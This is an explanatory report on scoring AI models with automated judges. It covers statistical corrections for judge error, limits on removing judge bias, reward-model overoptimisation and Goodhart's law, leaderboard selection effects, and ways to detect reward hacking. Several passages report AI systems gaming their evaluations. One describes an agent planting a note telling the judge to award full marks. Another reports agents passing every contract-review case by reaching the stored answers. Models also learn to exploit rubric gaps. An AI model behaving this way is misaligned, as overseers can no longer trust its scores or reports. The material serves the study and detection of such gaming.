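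Stratified sampling, which divides the outputs into groups and samples from each, might also help, because a judge that is weaker overall than the model it judges may be stronger in some groups. Dorner and colleagues looked for such groups among the 57 subjects in MMLU. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, Claude and Llama 3.1 405B, the multiplier stayed below two in every subject. When the stronger models judged GPT-4, the multiplier exceeded two in 6 subjects with Claude as the judge and in 1 with Llama.

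As a rule of thumb, Arawjo's simulations suggest that a judge is worth using when ρ² is at least 0.4 and not worth using when it is below 0.2. At 0.4, the labels combined with the judge are about as useful as 1.5 times as many labels alone. The ρ² of the judge in the example falls between these two thresholds.

A developer who finds the gain too small should stop using the judge's scores rather than use them uncorrected. Arawjo shows the risk of uncorrected scores with 860 real essays on four topics, scored from 1 to 5 by a panel of six AI judges. On a random sample of 30 essays per topic, the panel's agreement with trained raters was 0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, which researchers conventionally call "substantial". A standard test on the panel's scores found a significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), but the raters' scores for all 860 essays showed no significant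 difference (p = 0.47). The panel had overrated essays on one topic by 0.15 points and underrated those on another by 0.06. After prediction-powered correction, the false difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31).

Higher agreement can make such false findings more likely. In Arawjo's simulations of five-point ratings, the risk was highest when agreement was between 0.8 and 0.9. This is probably because a judge with little random error gives consistent scores, so a small bias towards one group looks like a real difference.

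### Using the judge's error rates

A developer can also correct a score using p, the share of good outputs the judge passes, and q, the share of bad outputs it fails. The previous section gave the judge's average score as (1 − q) + (p + q − 1)b, where b is the true share of good outputs. Solving for b gives:

b = (average score − (1 − q)) / (p + q − 1)

Epidemiologists have used this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. In AI evaluation, a developer could measure p and q once and reuse them for every new model, but only if the judge's p and q are the same for each model.

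Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. He compared Google's Gemma 3 12B with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B on the biology questions, where the answer key showed that Gemma was 4.8 points better. With Mistral Large as the judge, the results were:

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma 3, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
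| Judge's scores, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, one set of labels for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate labels for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Sharing one set of labels made the error worse and produced a confident estimate in the wrong direction. The judge was much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for Qwen (p + q − 1 = 0.38) than for Gemma (0.09). Random guessing would score 0. The correction divides by this value, so a small one magnifies any error in p or q. Prediction-powered inference got the direction right, but it overstated Gemma's lead and its interval missed the true value. Fiedler advises doubting every estimate when a judge is this poor.

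Each new model therefore needs its own labels, at least until a developer shows that the judge's error rates are stable across models. This removes much of the benefit of automated scoring, since developers usually want to score a model soon after training it, before anyone has labelled its outputs.

Sometimes a developer knows only roughly how often the judge is wrong. Suppose the judge passes 80% of a model's outputs, p is between 0.90 and 0.95, and q is between 0.60 and 0.80. By the formula above, the true score could be from 73% to 86%. Judging more outputs would estimate the pass rate more precisely, but it wouldn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from not knowing p and q exactly.

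Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) combine such bounds with a few labels in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*. They first use the labelled outputs to calculate a range for each error rate that has a 75% chance of containing the true value. They then find the true score, p and q that make the observed labels and verdicts most likely, while keeping p and q within their ranges. This method is called constrained maximum likelihood. The bounds limit how far a small, unlucky sample can distort the estimates of the judge's error rates.

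On toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, the method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of prediction-powered inference, roughly the same improvement as adding 10% more labels. Grouping outputs by the judge's confidence and estimating each group separately increased the reduction to as much as 23% on the comments and over 30% on the replies. The reductions were largest when the fewest labels were available.

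Wrong bounds, however, introduce a bias that extra data won't remove. Shen and colleagues analysed this bias in the simple case where the developer fixes each error rate at a single value. When bad outputs are rare, the score is most sensitive to a mistake about how often the judge marks good outputs as bad. If 5% of outputs are bad, a one-point error in that rate shifts the score 19 times as much as a one-point error in how often the judge catches bad ones.

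This method still needs labeled outputs from the model under test, because Shen and colleagues derive their bounds from those labels. They suggest future work could use information about a judge from tasks with more labels. Fiedler's biology result is a reason for caution, because the judge's error rates differed sharply between two models answering the same questions.

### Separating quality from a judge's tastes

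Developers often rank answers by having a judge compare them in pairs, and they may try to remove a known bias, such as a taste for elaborate answers, without any trusted labels. They usually add the bias to a statistical model of the comparisons and estimate its size. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves that the size of the bias can't be estimated from comparisons alone.

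The statistical model, an extension of one called Bradley–Terry, gives each answer a a quality θₐ and a feature value xₐ, which is 1 if the answer is elaborate and 0 if it is terse. When the judge sees answer a first and answer b second, the log-odds that it picks a are:

(θₐ − θᵦ) + c(xₐ − xᵦ) + κ

Here c is the strength of the judge's bias toward elaboration, and κ is its bias toward whichever answer comes first. For any number δ, adding δx to the quality of every answer and subtracting δ from c leaves every predicted probability unchanged, because the quality terms increase by δ(xₐ − xᵦ) and the elaboration term decreases by the same amount.

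Suppose the judge prefers an elaborate answer to a terse one with log-odds of 2. The elaborate answer might be better by 2 and the judge unbiased, or the answers might be equally good and the judge biased by 2 toward elaborate answers. Comparing them with other answers doesn't help, because each answer's style is the same in every comparison. The comparisons reveal only how good an answer looks to this judge, which is the sum θ + cx, where θ is the answer's quality, x is its elaborateness, and c is the strength of the judge's bias.

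Xu and colleagues confirmed this on 48 sets of real verdicts from four judges. They could adjust the qualities to fit the verdicts equally well whatever value they chose for c, and collecting 26 times as many comparisons did not change this.

Software can still produce a "debiased" ranking, but it has to assume how much of an answer's success is due to quality. It usually assumes that quality is unrelated to the feature. Xu and colleagues first tested the correction where this assumption was true, using sets of 30 answers in which elaboration was unrelated to the number of correct statements. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, the correction raised the share of the five best answers found from 50% to 82%. For most of the strongest judges it changed nothing, because their rankings were already right. On SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries, people rated longer summaries higher, so the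 correction removed real differences in quality from the scores, and the share of the best summaries found fell from 52% to 43%.

A developer can use a few trusted comparisons, or anchors, to decide whether to apply the correction. The developer ranks the answers with and without it, and keeps it only if the corrected ranking agrees with the anchors at least as well as the uncorrected one. Xu and colleagues tested this rule on 60 sets of answers, drawing 100 random samples of anchors for each. With five anchors, the rule wrongly kept the correction in 2 of 6,000 trials. With ten or more, it never did, though 60 sets are too few to rule out a failure rate of up to 6%.

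Because the rule was cautious, it also accepted only 22% of helpful corrections with 5 anchors and 59% with 40. In the cases where the correction helped, the rule's rankings with 40 anchors found 76% of the best answers on average, while always applying the correction would have found 85%.

The other remedy needs no trusted labels. The developer writes the same content twice, once tersely and once elaborately, and includes both versions in the comparisons. Because the content is the same, the judge's choice between the two versions reflects only its bias toward elaborate writing and its bias toward whichever version comes first. The developer can easily measure the second bias by swapping the order.

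With 8 pieces of content rendered both ways, the best value of c fitted the verdicts about 49,000 times better than the worst value within 1 of it. Without this pairing, every value fitted equally well. The evidence grew stronger as the researchers added content, up to 40 pieces.

Soumik's test for style bias, described in the previous section, used the same idea with markdown and plain prose. This kind of test depends on the two versions being equally good, which is hard to guarantee if the extra words explain something or introduce a mistake. It also measures only the features that the developer thought to vary. Prediction-powered inference corrects the average effect of every bias, including those nobody has noticed, but it requires trusted labels.

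### When the hardest outputs have no labels

Prediction-powered inference assumes that the labelled outputs are a random sample of the outputs the score is meant to describe. Song and colleagues violated this assumption by making the chance that a house's price was missing depend on the price itself. Every method they tried gave biased results, including one that ignored the predictions and used only the known prices. The same thing would happen if mathematicians labelled only the AI-written proofs they could follow, because their labels would show how the automated judge does only on those proofs.

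Judges may do much worse on the others. *RubricEval* (2026) tested how well judges decide whether an answer meets one item of a rubric. Strong judges were right about 90% of the time on the easy items. On the hard ones, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were right only about 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. These figures come from different judges, but a correction measured on the easy items would be a poor guide to the hard ones.

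It makes sense for a developer to label a larger share of the hard outputs and give each of those labels less weight in the average, so that hard outputs don't count for more than their share. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that newer versions of the method let a developer choose what to label next based on earlier results. But every output needs some chance of being labeled, because no weighting can make up for a group of outputs that has no chance of being labeled.

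Experts can sometimes label a hard output if they have enough time. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes hard test questions on which experts disagree, so several of them must deliberate before settling on an answer. This is expensive, but a developer who needs to label only a random sample can spend far more on each label than if they had to label the whole set.

If no one can label the hard outputs, the developer has to assume that the judge makes the same kinds of errors on them as on easier ones, at the same rates. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) gives two conditions for using labels from one kind of material to correct scores on another. Similar items must have the same chance of being good in both, and the labelled material must include examples of every kind of item in the new material. The second condition fails when the hard outputs are unlike anything experts have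 labelled.

As an example, *Resolution Is Not Accessibility* (2026) estimates how often a program that identifies clothes in photographs is wrong when the photographs are rotated by 20 degrees. Given the paper's assumption about how much rotation could change the error rate, no number of labels on upright photographs alone could make the estimate precise enough. Labelling some upright and some rotated photographs made it precise enough.

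Suppose a model writes 10,000 proofs, and experts can check only 7,000 of them. The experts label a random sample of the 7,000 and estimate that 90% are correct. The true score for all 10,000 could then be as low as 63%, if all the uncheckable proofs are wrong, or as high as 93%, if they are all right. More labels on the 7,000 won't narrow that range much. The automated judge's verdicts on the other 3,000 won't either, unless the developer assumes something about how often those verdicts are wrong. The developer can report a corrected score for the 7,000 alone, or look for a non-human way to label a random sample of the rest, such as a proof checker.

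## What happens to a score when a model is optimised against it

The corrections in the previous section rely on labels from a random sample of outputs. But developers often want to score outputs that the judge helped choose. A developer might generate 100 answers to each question and keep the one with the highest score, a method called *best-of-n sampling*. The judge's average error can be zero over all 100 answers and still be large on the ones the developer keeps.

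### Noise and rare flaws

Random error alone can make the highest-scoring output look better than it is. Suppose an output's score is its true quality plus an error, and the two are independent normal variables, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 such scores is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, or about 3.5. Because quality and error vary equally, each contributes half of that on average. The winning output is therefore only about 1.8 better than an average output, and the other half of its score is error.

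Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula for normal variables. When both averages are zero, it is:

expected true quality = score × Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(error)]

With errors like these, the output a developer selects is worse than its score suggests, but sampling more outputs never makes the selected one worse on average. The highest-scoring of 10,000 outputs scores about 5.4 and is about 2.7 better than average.

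Rare flaws are more dangerous. Suppose 1 output in 1,000 has a flaw that wrongly earns it a higher score than any output without the flaw. A random sample of 200 labelled outputs has an 82% chance of containing no flawed output, and the flaw changes the agreement rate by at most a tenth of a percentage point. A flawed output will score highest in any set that includes one, and the chance that n outputs include at least one is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is about 10% for 100 outputs, 63% for 1,000 and 99% for 5,000.

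*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. If two judges differ only on a top-scoring share δ of outputs, the expected quality of the best-of-n outputs they select differs by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ times the full range of quality. This bound stays small until n gets close to 1/δ. A developer who has tested best-of-n with 100 samples therefore can't conclude that it is safe with 10,000.

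Whether extra sampling eventually does harm depends largely on how common very large errors are. Gui and colleagues analysed cases where true quality has an upper limit and the errors don't depend on it. With normal errors, the top-scoring output keeps getting better as more are sampled. With Laplace errors, where each extra point of error is rarer by a constant factor, its quality levels off below the maximum. With heavy-tailed errors, where huge errors are much more common than under a normal curve, the top score is eventually due almost entirely to a huge error, and the output is no better than one picked at random. If the errors vary most on bad outputs, the top-scoring output can be worse than random even when the errors are normal.

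*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) had already shown that too much optimisation can be useless or harmful, depending on these tails. Heavy tails don't guarantee harm, though. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows that the top-scoring answer can keep improving if most of the extreme scores go to correct answers.

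Gui and colleagues also looked for the problem in real data, with 13 reward models, five tasks and 32 answers per prompt. In 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than the average answer, and all six were on the same programming benchmark. In the worst case, picking the highest-scoring of 32 programs gave a correct one 17 percentage points less often than picking at random. Ordinary ranking accuracy was about as good as a measure designed for the purpose at predicting where limiting the number of samples would help. So conventional validation catches many bad judges when the number of samples is small, but training can search much further than 32 samples.

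The corrections from the previous section still work if the developer draws the labelled sample from the selected outputs. The developer needs new labels whenever n changes or the model trains further, because the selected outputs change too.

### The experiment with a "gold" reward model

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurement of how true quality changes as a model is optimised against a reward model. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called it the gold model. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers written by a GPT-3 model. They used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a language model against each small reward model, by either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement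 learning, and tracked the gold model's score.

They measured the amount of optimisation by *KL divergence*, which describes how far a model's outputs have moved from those of the original model. For each output of the optimised model, one calculates how many times likelier it is under the optimised model than under the original, then takes the logarithm and averages over many outputs. The result is 0 if nothing has changed. For best-of-n sampling, Gao and colleagues used the formula KL = log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 3.6 for 100 samples and 10 for 60,000. (Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that this is strictly an upper bound.)

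Let d be the square root of the KL divergence and R the gain in the gold score over the original model. Two curves fitted the results well:

best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The values of α and β depend on the method and the reward model. For best-of-n, α is the initial rate of improvement and β determines how quickly the reward model's errors reduce it. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β, where the gain is α²/4β, and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. The reward model's score keeps rising long after the peak. For reinforcement learning, the formula gives a peak at d = e^(α/β − 1).

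Best-of-n takes a great many samples to lose its gain, because KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. The gain reaches zero at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times what it was at the peak. If the peak came at 100 samples, the formula implies that the gain would disappear at about 5 million. The researchers did not test anything close to that many, but they chose the formula using data up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

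The riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" illustrates the effect. When a small reward model selected from 10 answers, it picked "A sponge". From 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, which it scored far higher than the sponge but the gold model, a larger reward model, scored far lower. From 30,000, it picked an answer about a pothole, which the gold model also scored above the sponge. The gold model evidently made errors too, and the experiment measures only how far the small model departs from the gold model, not how far the gold model departs from people.

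Larger reward models reached higher gold scores and had a smaller β. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Developers often try to keep the model close to its starting point by subtracting a penalty from the reward in proportion to the KL divergence between the two. At a given KL divergence in this experiment, the penalty raised the reward model's score but didn't measurably improve the gold score. It had about the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

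### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone uses them for control. The usual wording today is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces this version to Keith Hoskin in 1996 and credits Marilyn Strathern with popularising it a year later.

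Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen.

- **Regressional.** Selecting for a high score also selects for lucky errors. The best of 100 outputs in the first example scored 3.5 but was only 1.8 better than average. Any imperfect measure has this problem.
- **Extremal.** Optimisation pushes outputs into a range where the usual relationship between score and quality no longer holds. A reward model trained on short answers might learn that longer is better, which was true of those answers, and then give top marks to a rambling answer of 5,000 words.
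- **Causal.** A feature goes along with quality without producing it. Answers with many references may tend to be accurate because their writers did more research. Training a model to add references then raises the score without any more research behind it.
- **Adversarial.** Someone with different goals exploits the measure. An AI agent might add a note to its report telling the judge to award full marks.

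If normally distributed errors were the only problem, the gold score would never fall as the reward model's score rose. It did fall, so Gao and colleagues attribute the decline, and most of β, to extremal effects. They think regressional effects reduce α. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional effects to interpolation and extremal effects to extrapolation, and notes that extremal failures are harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply outside the familiar range.

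The distinction also affects the choice of remedy. A developer can stop several times during training to collect new comparisons of the model's latest answers and train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues did not test this, but they calculated that, under simplifying assumptions, doing it in k equal stages adds βd log k to the final gold score. It reduces the extremal part of the problem, because each new reward model is trained on more recent outputs, but it doesn't affect the loss from random error, which is part of α.

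They also didn't expect their models to be capable of adversarial strategies, and warned that the curves might no longer hold once models were. AI agents have since cheated on tests, as a later section describes, so it would be unwise to use the 2022 curves to predict how much optimisation is safe for a current agent.

### What newer experiments add

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no clean formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. In their model, true quality varies normally between outputs with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all possible outputs is relevant to any given prompt. With M comparisons as training data and a KL divergence of at most K, the gain in true quality can't exceed:

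σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. More optimisation raises the limit until K reaches log(1 + 2pM). Beyond that point, the comparisons contain too little information to support further gains, and a developer who continues optimising risks exploiting errors. Adding comparisons raises the limit slowly. With p at 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises it by only about 40%.

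The researchers tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest reward model, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, while a straight line in M explained 57%. A curve in plain log M explained 99.0%, though the square root fitted significantly better for the two larger reward models. The pattern roughly held even when random noise changed a third of the labels. The researchers picked or reweighted existing answers in these tests and did not train a language model.

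In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to write stories, using AI judges as the source of reward. A model wrote two stories for each prompt, a judge picked the better one, and training made the model more likely to write stories like the winner. The gold standard was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes. It agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs.

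They compared judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that give only the verdict. On a fixed set of human-written stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often at every size. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the language model trained with the verdict-only judge reached a higher peak rating from the gold judge, and the difference was statistically clear in five of the eight. Extra training also raised one reasoning judge's accuracy from 79.2% after 250 steps to 82.3% after 300, but the earlier version trained the better writer.

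So a developer who chose a judge by its accuracy on existing stories would usually have picked the worse one for training. Reasoning itself may not be the cause, because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently. The gold judge was verdict-only and from the same Qwen family, so it may have shared some preferences with the verdict-only judges. Another Qwen model compared 80 pairs of stories from the best versions and chose the verdict-only side 42 times, which is close to even.

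High ratings could also hide an obvious fault. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the top-rated version trained by a verdict-only judge opened with the same line. A judge that compares two stories at a time cannot detect that thousands of others begin the same way.

The results also qualify the earlier finding about language model size. With a reasoning judge, the gold ratings of the two smallest models peaked at about step 460, near the end of training. Ratings peaked around step 320 for a model with 4 billion parameters and around step 130 for one with 8 billion, although the 8-billion model's peak was the highest. Larger models may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, at least in this kind of training.

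### Four routes from a score to a gamed output

A judge's errors can affect what users see through training and best-of-n sampling. They can also do so when developers rewrite a model's instructions to raise its score, or release the highest-scoring of several versions of the model.

| Route | What changes | What limits the search for errors | Where the errors end up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The model's parameters | Computing budget, length of training | Potentially every later output |
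| Best-of-n sampling | Which output the developer keeps | Number of samples | The winning outputs |
| Rewriting prompts | The model's instructions or examples | Number of rewrites, length of the prompt | Every output that uses the prompt |
| Choosing a version | Which model the developer releases | Number of versions | Every output of the released model |

Best-of-n can only find flaws that the original model already produces occasionally, while training can make a behaviour common even if the original model almost never showed it. A rewritten prompt is easy to read, but its effects are hard to predict. Wahi describes a deployed system whose task included identifying defects. Rewriting the prompt led the model to use vocabulary favoured by the judge, and the share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model's precision in identifying defects didn't change.

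Whether one of these routes makes a score more misleading depends on whether it moves the model towards the judge's errors. Training isn't necessarily the most dangerous route just because it can move a model furthest. Wahi shows this with a small example. Suppose a model produces three kinds of output equally often, all worthless, and the judge gives full marks to one kind and nothing to the others. Raising the overrated kind from 33% to 40% of outputs gives a KL divergence of only 0.013 and makes the score more misleading. Cutting it to 15% in favour of another kind gives a KL divergence of 0.28, more than 20 times as large, but makes the score less misleading. A limit on KL divergence caps how much worse the overrating can get, provided the errors have a known range. A limit on the number of words in a prompt doesn't, since one new sentence can change a model's behaviour completely.

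### Gaming an evaluation without training on it

Choosing between versions of a model by score is the easiest form of optimisation to overlook, because the score is never used in training. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, using Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models. The votes come from people, but the same statistics apply to an automated score.

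Singh and colleagues found that some developers could test many versions privately and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before its Llama 4 release. To see how much this could help, they submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

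Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. It added that any developer may submit as many versions as it likes if there is capacity. Arena is right that the difference is noise, but a developer that publishes only its best score benefits from that noise. The margins were about ±21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11 if they are 95% intervals. The best of 27 identical copies would then score about 22 points too high on average.

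According to The Decoder, the operators also argued that it is good if testing helps developers find the version people prefer. That is a reasonable defence of part of the gain, because versions differ and the winner is probably somewhat better at pleasing voters as well as luckier. A fresh round of votes on the winner alone would show how much of its lead was luck. Arena's policy, last updated in April 2026, requires developers to confirm in writing that a model tested before release is identical to the one they intend to release. This prevents a developer from testing one model and releasing another, but a model that won by luck would still meet the requirement.

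Statistical corrections can help when fresh data isn't available. In simulations with known true scores, *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) found that a correction based on resampling reduced the inflation of the winning score. Models half a percentage point apart remained hard to rank.

Developers can also tune a model to a leaderboard by training on its data, without using its scores as a reward. Singh and colleagues trained models on varying amounts of data from Chatbot Arena. Raising the Arena share of the training data from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The benefit on other tasks was limited.

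The same thing can happen to a careful developer that keeps its test questions out of training. Suppose the developer produces 30 versions of a model, scores each on the same 500 held-out questions, and releases the version with the highest score. If every version's true pass rate is 80%, each measured score has a standard error of about 1.8 points, and the best of the 30 will score about 84%. The reported score is then about 4 points too high, even though the developer used the test to make only one decision.

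The 30 versions may also differ in ways that the judge wrongly rewards. If some write more markdown and the judge favours markdown, the developer will tend to release a version that writes more of it. Scoring the released version once on new questions would remove the 4 points of luck, but the same judge would still favour markdown. Wahi similarly distinguishes new test questions, which can expose a model that has memorised the old ones, from a new evaluator, which can expose a model that exploits the old evaluator. A developer who has chosen a version by its test score needs both new questions and a new evaluator.

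## Detecting scores that have been gamed

A rising score looks the same whether a model is improving or learning to exploit its judge. To tell the two apart, a developer needs a second measurement that the model wasn't trained to improve, such as another judge's verdicts or a record of what an AI agent did. Researchers usually call gaming during training *reward hacking*.

### Judges kept out of training

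One check is to rescore the outputs with judges that were not used in training. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues did this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) while training the small model Qwen2.5-7B to answer open-ended medical and science questions. Each question had its own rubric. A training judge decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the share of the rubric's total weight that the answer earned.

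The researchers trained the model four times, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) in both medicine and science. Every 25 training steps, a panel of three newer models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the answers to 300 test questions against the same rubrics. On answers from the untrained model, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both fields. The weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. Most of its errors were passing criteria that the panel failed, which training can exploit. In science, it wrongly passed 19.8% of criteria and wrongly failed 4.4%.

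The researchers then asked how much of the credit a model had newly earned was undeserved. They called this the *exploitation rate*:

exploitation rate = Σ(w × N × J) / Σ(w × N)

The sums run over every criterion of every test question.

- *w* is the criterion's weight.
- *N* is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but didn't 25 steps earlier, and 0 otherwise.
- *J* is 1 if all three panel judges reject the criterion, and 0 otherwise.

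If a model earns new credit for criteria worth 200 points, and the whole panel rejects criteria worth 80 of those points, the exploitation rate is 40%.

With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Larger versions of the model (14 and 32 billion parameters) did no better with the weak judge in medicine, where their rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

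A rise in the share of new credits that are wrong is better evidence of gaming than a high share. A model's answers vary from one test to the next, so even a model that has stopped learning will earn some new credits, and some of those will be wrong because the judge makes random errors. The share can also rise without gaming, because wrong credits make up more of the total as real improvements run out. But there is separate evidence that the medical answers got worse. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics from physicians, the model trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The model trained with the strong judge finished at 0.316.

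Mahmoud and colleagues used AI models to sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the judge's mistake. Three kinds of mistake were about equally common:

- **Partial answers (36%).** The criterion asks for several things, and the judge credits an answer that contains only some of them. For example, an answer might name a drug's side effect but not say when to stop taking the drug.
- **Unstated claims (35%).** The judge credits something the answer never says, because it seems implied.
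- **Loose matches (29%).** The answer is on the right topic or mentions a related idea, but it doesn't make the specific claim that the criterion requires.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Splitting compound criteria into separate items might prevent many of the partial-answer mistakes.

The panel also consists of AI models, so its verdicts aren't trusted labels. The researchers measured how well the panel members and the strong training judge agreed with medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria in each field. They used macro-F1, which gives passes and fails equal weight and has a maximum of 100. Panel members scored between 79 and 81, and the training judge scored 80 in both fields. Some of the 15% to 28% of new credits that the panel rejected may therefore have been correct. The panel may also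 miss errors that all the models share, a problem covered in the next section.

The earlier warning about tuning a judge on the labels used to check it also applies to outside judges. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example from a study of AI systems that improve by rewriting their own prompts. One such system tuned a judge of code quality until it exactly matched the reference scores for 12 of 15 codebases (80%). On the full set of 54, which included those 15, it matched only 51.9%. If it still matched those 12, it matched 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Overfitting may not explain the whole drop, because senior engineers had scored the 15 codebases, while an AI model calibrated to their scores had labelled the other 39.

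### Scoring with and without the rubric

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward a bad answer if the rubric leaves something out. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the capital of France. The rubric checks only that the answer names Paris, so an answer that places Paris in Asia would get full marks, even from a second judge using the same rubric.

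Developers can look for such gaps by having the same judges compare answers twice, once with the rubric and once on general quality. Mahmoud and colleagues did this for the medical model trained with the strong judge, using the three panel models and 500 questions. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions. Without it, the panel preferred the original model's answer on 78.4%. The panel's average ratings without the rubric, from 1 to 7, were:

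| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model's answers were nearly three times as long, and only completeness improved. The rubrics probably encouraged this, because about 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% rewarded them for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Adding material could therefore earn many points and lose few. On HealthBench questions, the trained model's overall rating also fell, but only by 0.24 points.

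The prompt for the judges without the rubric still told them to count false claims and to rate a long answer with several errors below a shorter, accurate one, which may explain part of their preference for the original model. When verdicts with and without a rubric differ, a developer still needs trusted labels to find out which is right. Judges who can't recognise a wrong dose, for example, may miss it with or without the rubric.

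Yang and colleagues try to find gaps in a rubric before training begins. One AI model tries to write a poor answer that meets every criterion. If the answer gets full marks and a second model confirms that it has a serious flaw, a third revises the rubric so that the answer loses marks. This repeats for up to seven rounds. Across nine test sets, the revised rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one go. Training with the revised rubrics also gave the best results in 13 of 15 experiments. The method can only fix flaws that the models can think of and recognise.

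### Signals that need no judge

Having a panel mark every criterion throughout training is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the *self-internalization gap*, which uses only the probabilities that the model in training assigns to text. The model first writes ten answers to each test question with the rubric in its prompt. The researchers then calculate how likely the same model would be to write those answers without seeing the rubric:

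gap = average of (log-probability without the rubric − log-probability with the rubric)

Each log-probability is an average per token, which is a word or part of a word. The gap is normally negative, because the model is more likely to write these answers when it is given the rubric. It moves towards zero as the model learns to write the same kind of answer without the rubric. If training instead teaches the model only to fool the judge, the gap should stop closing or widen again.

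In all four training runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. The gap peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score, while the training judge's score kept rising until the end or very near it. In weak-judge medical runs with three sizes of model, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13% of the best panel score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the training judge's peak. The gap's peak was a good place to stop, but stopping there made little difference in these runs.

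This method only works if the model can already write good answers when it sees the rubric. It could in the weak-judge medical run, where the panel gave those answers an average of 0.81 out of 1, compared with 0.35 for answers written without the rubric. But telling a model that a proof must be correct won't help if the proof is beyond its ability. The gap also doesn't reveal flaws in the rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training, even though the panel preferred the original model's answers when it judged without the rubric.

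Another signal is a pass on a test case that no model could pass without access to the answer. Wahi discovered the value of such cases by accident in a set of 47 contract-review cases. One had a faulty expected answer, which required the agent to report a full stop in a standard opening clause as a fatal violation. Agents still passed all 47 cases because they had reached the stored answers. With the same instructions but no access to the answers, agents scored 68.1%. Across six sets of tests, agents that could reach the answers always scored 100%, while those without access scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

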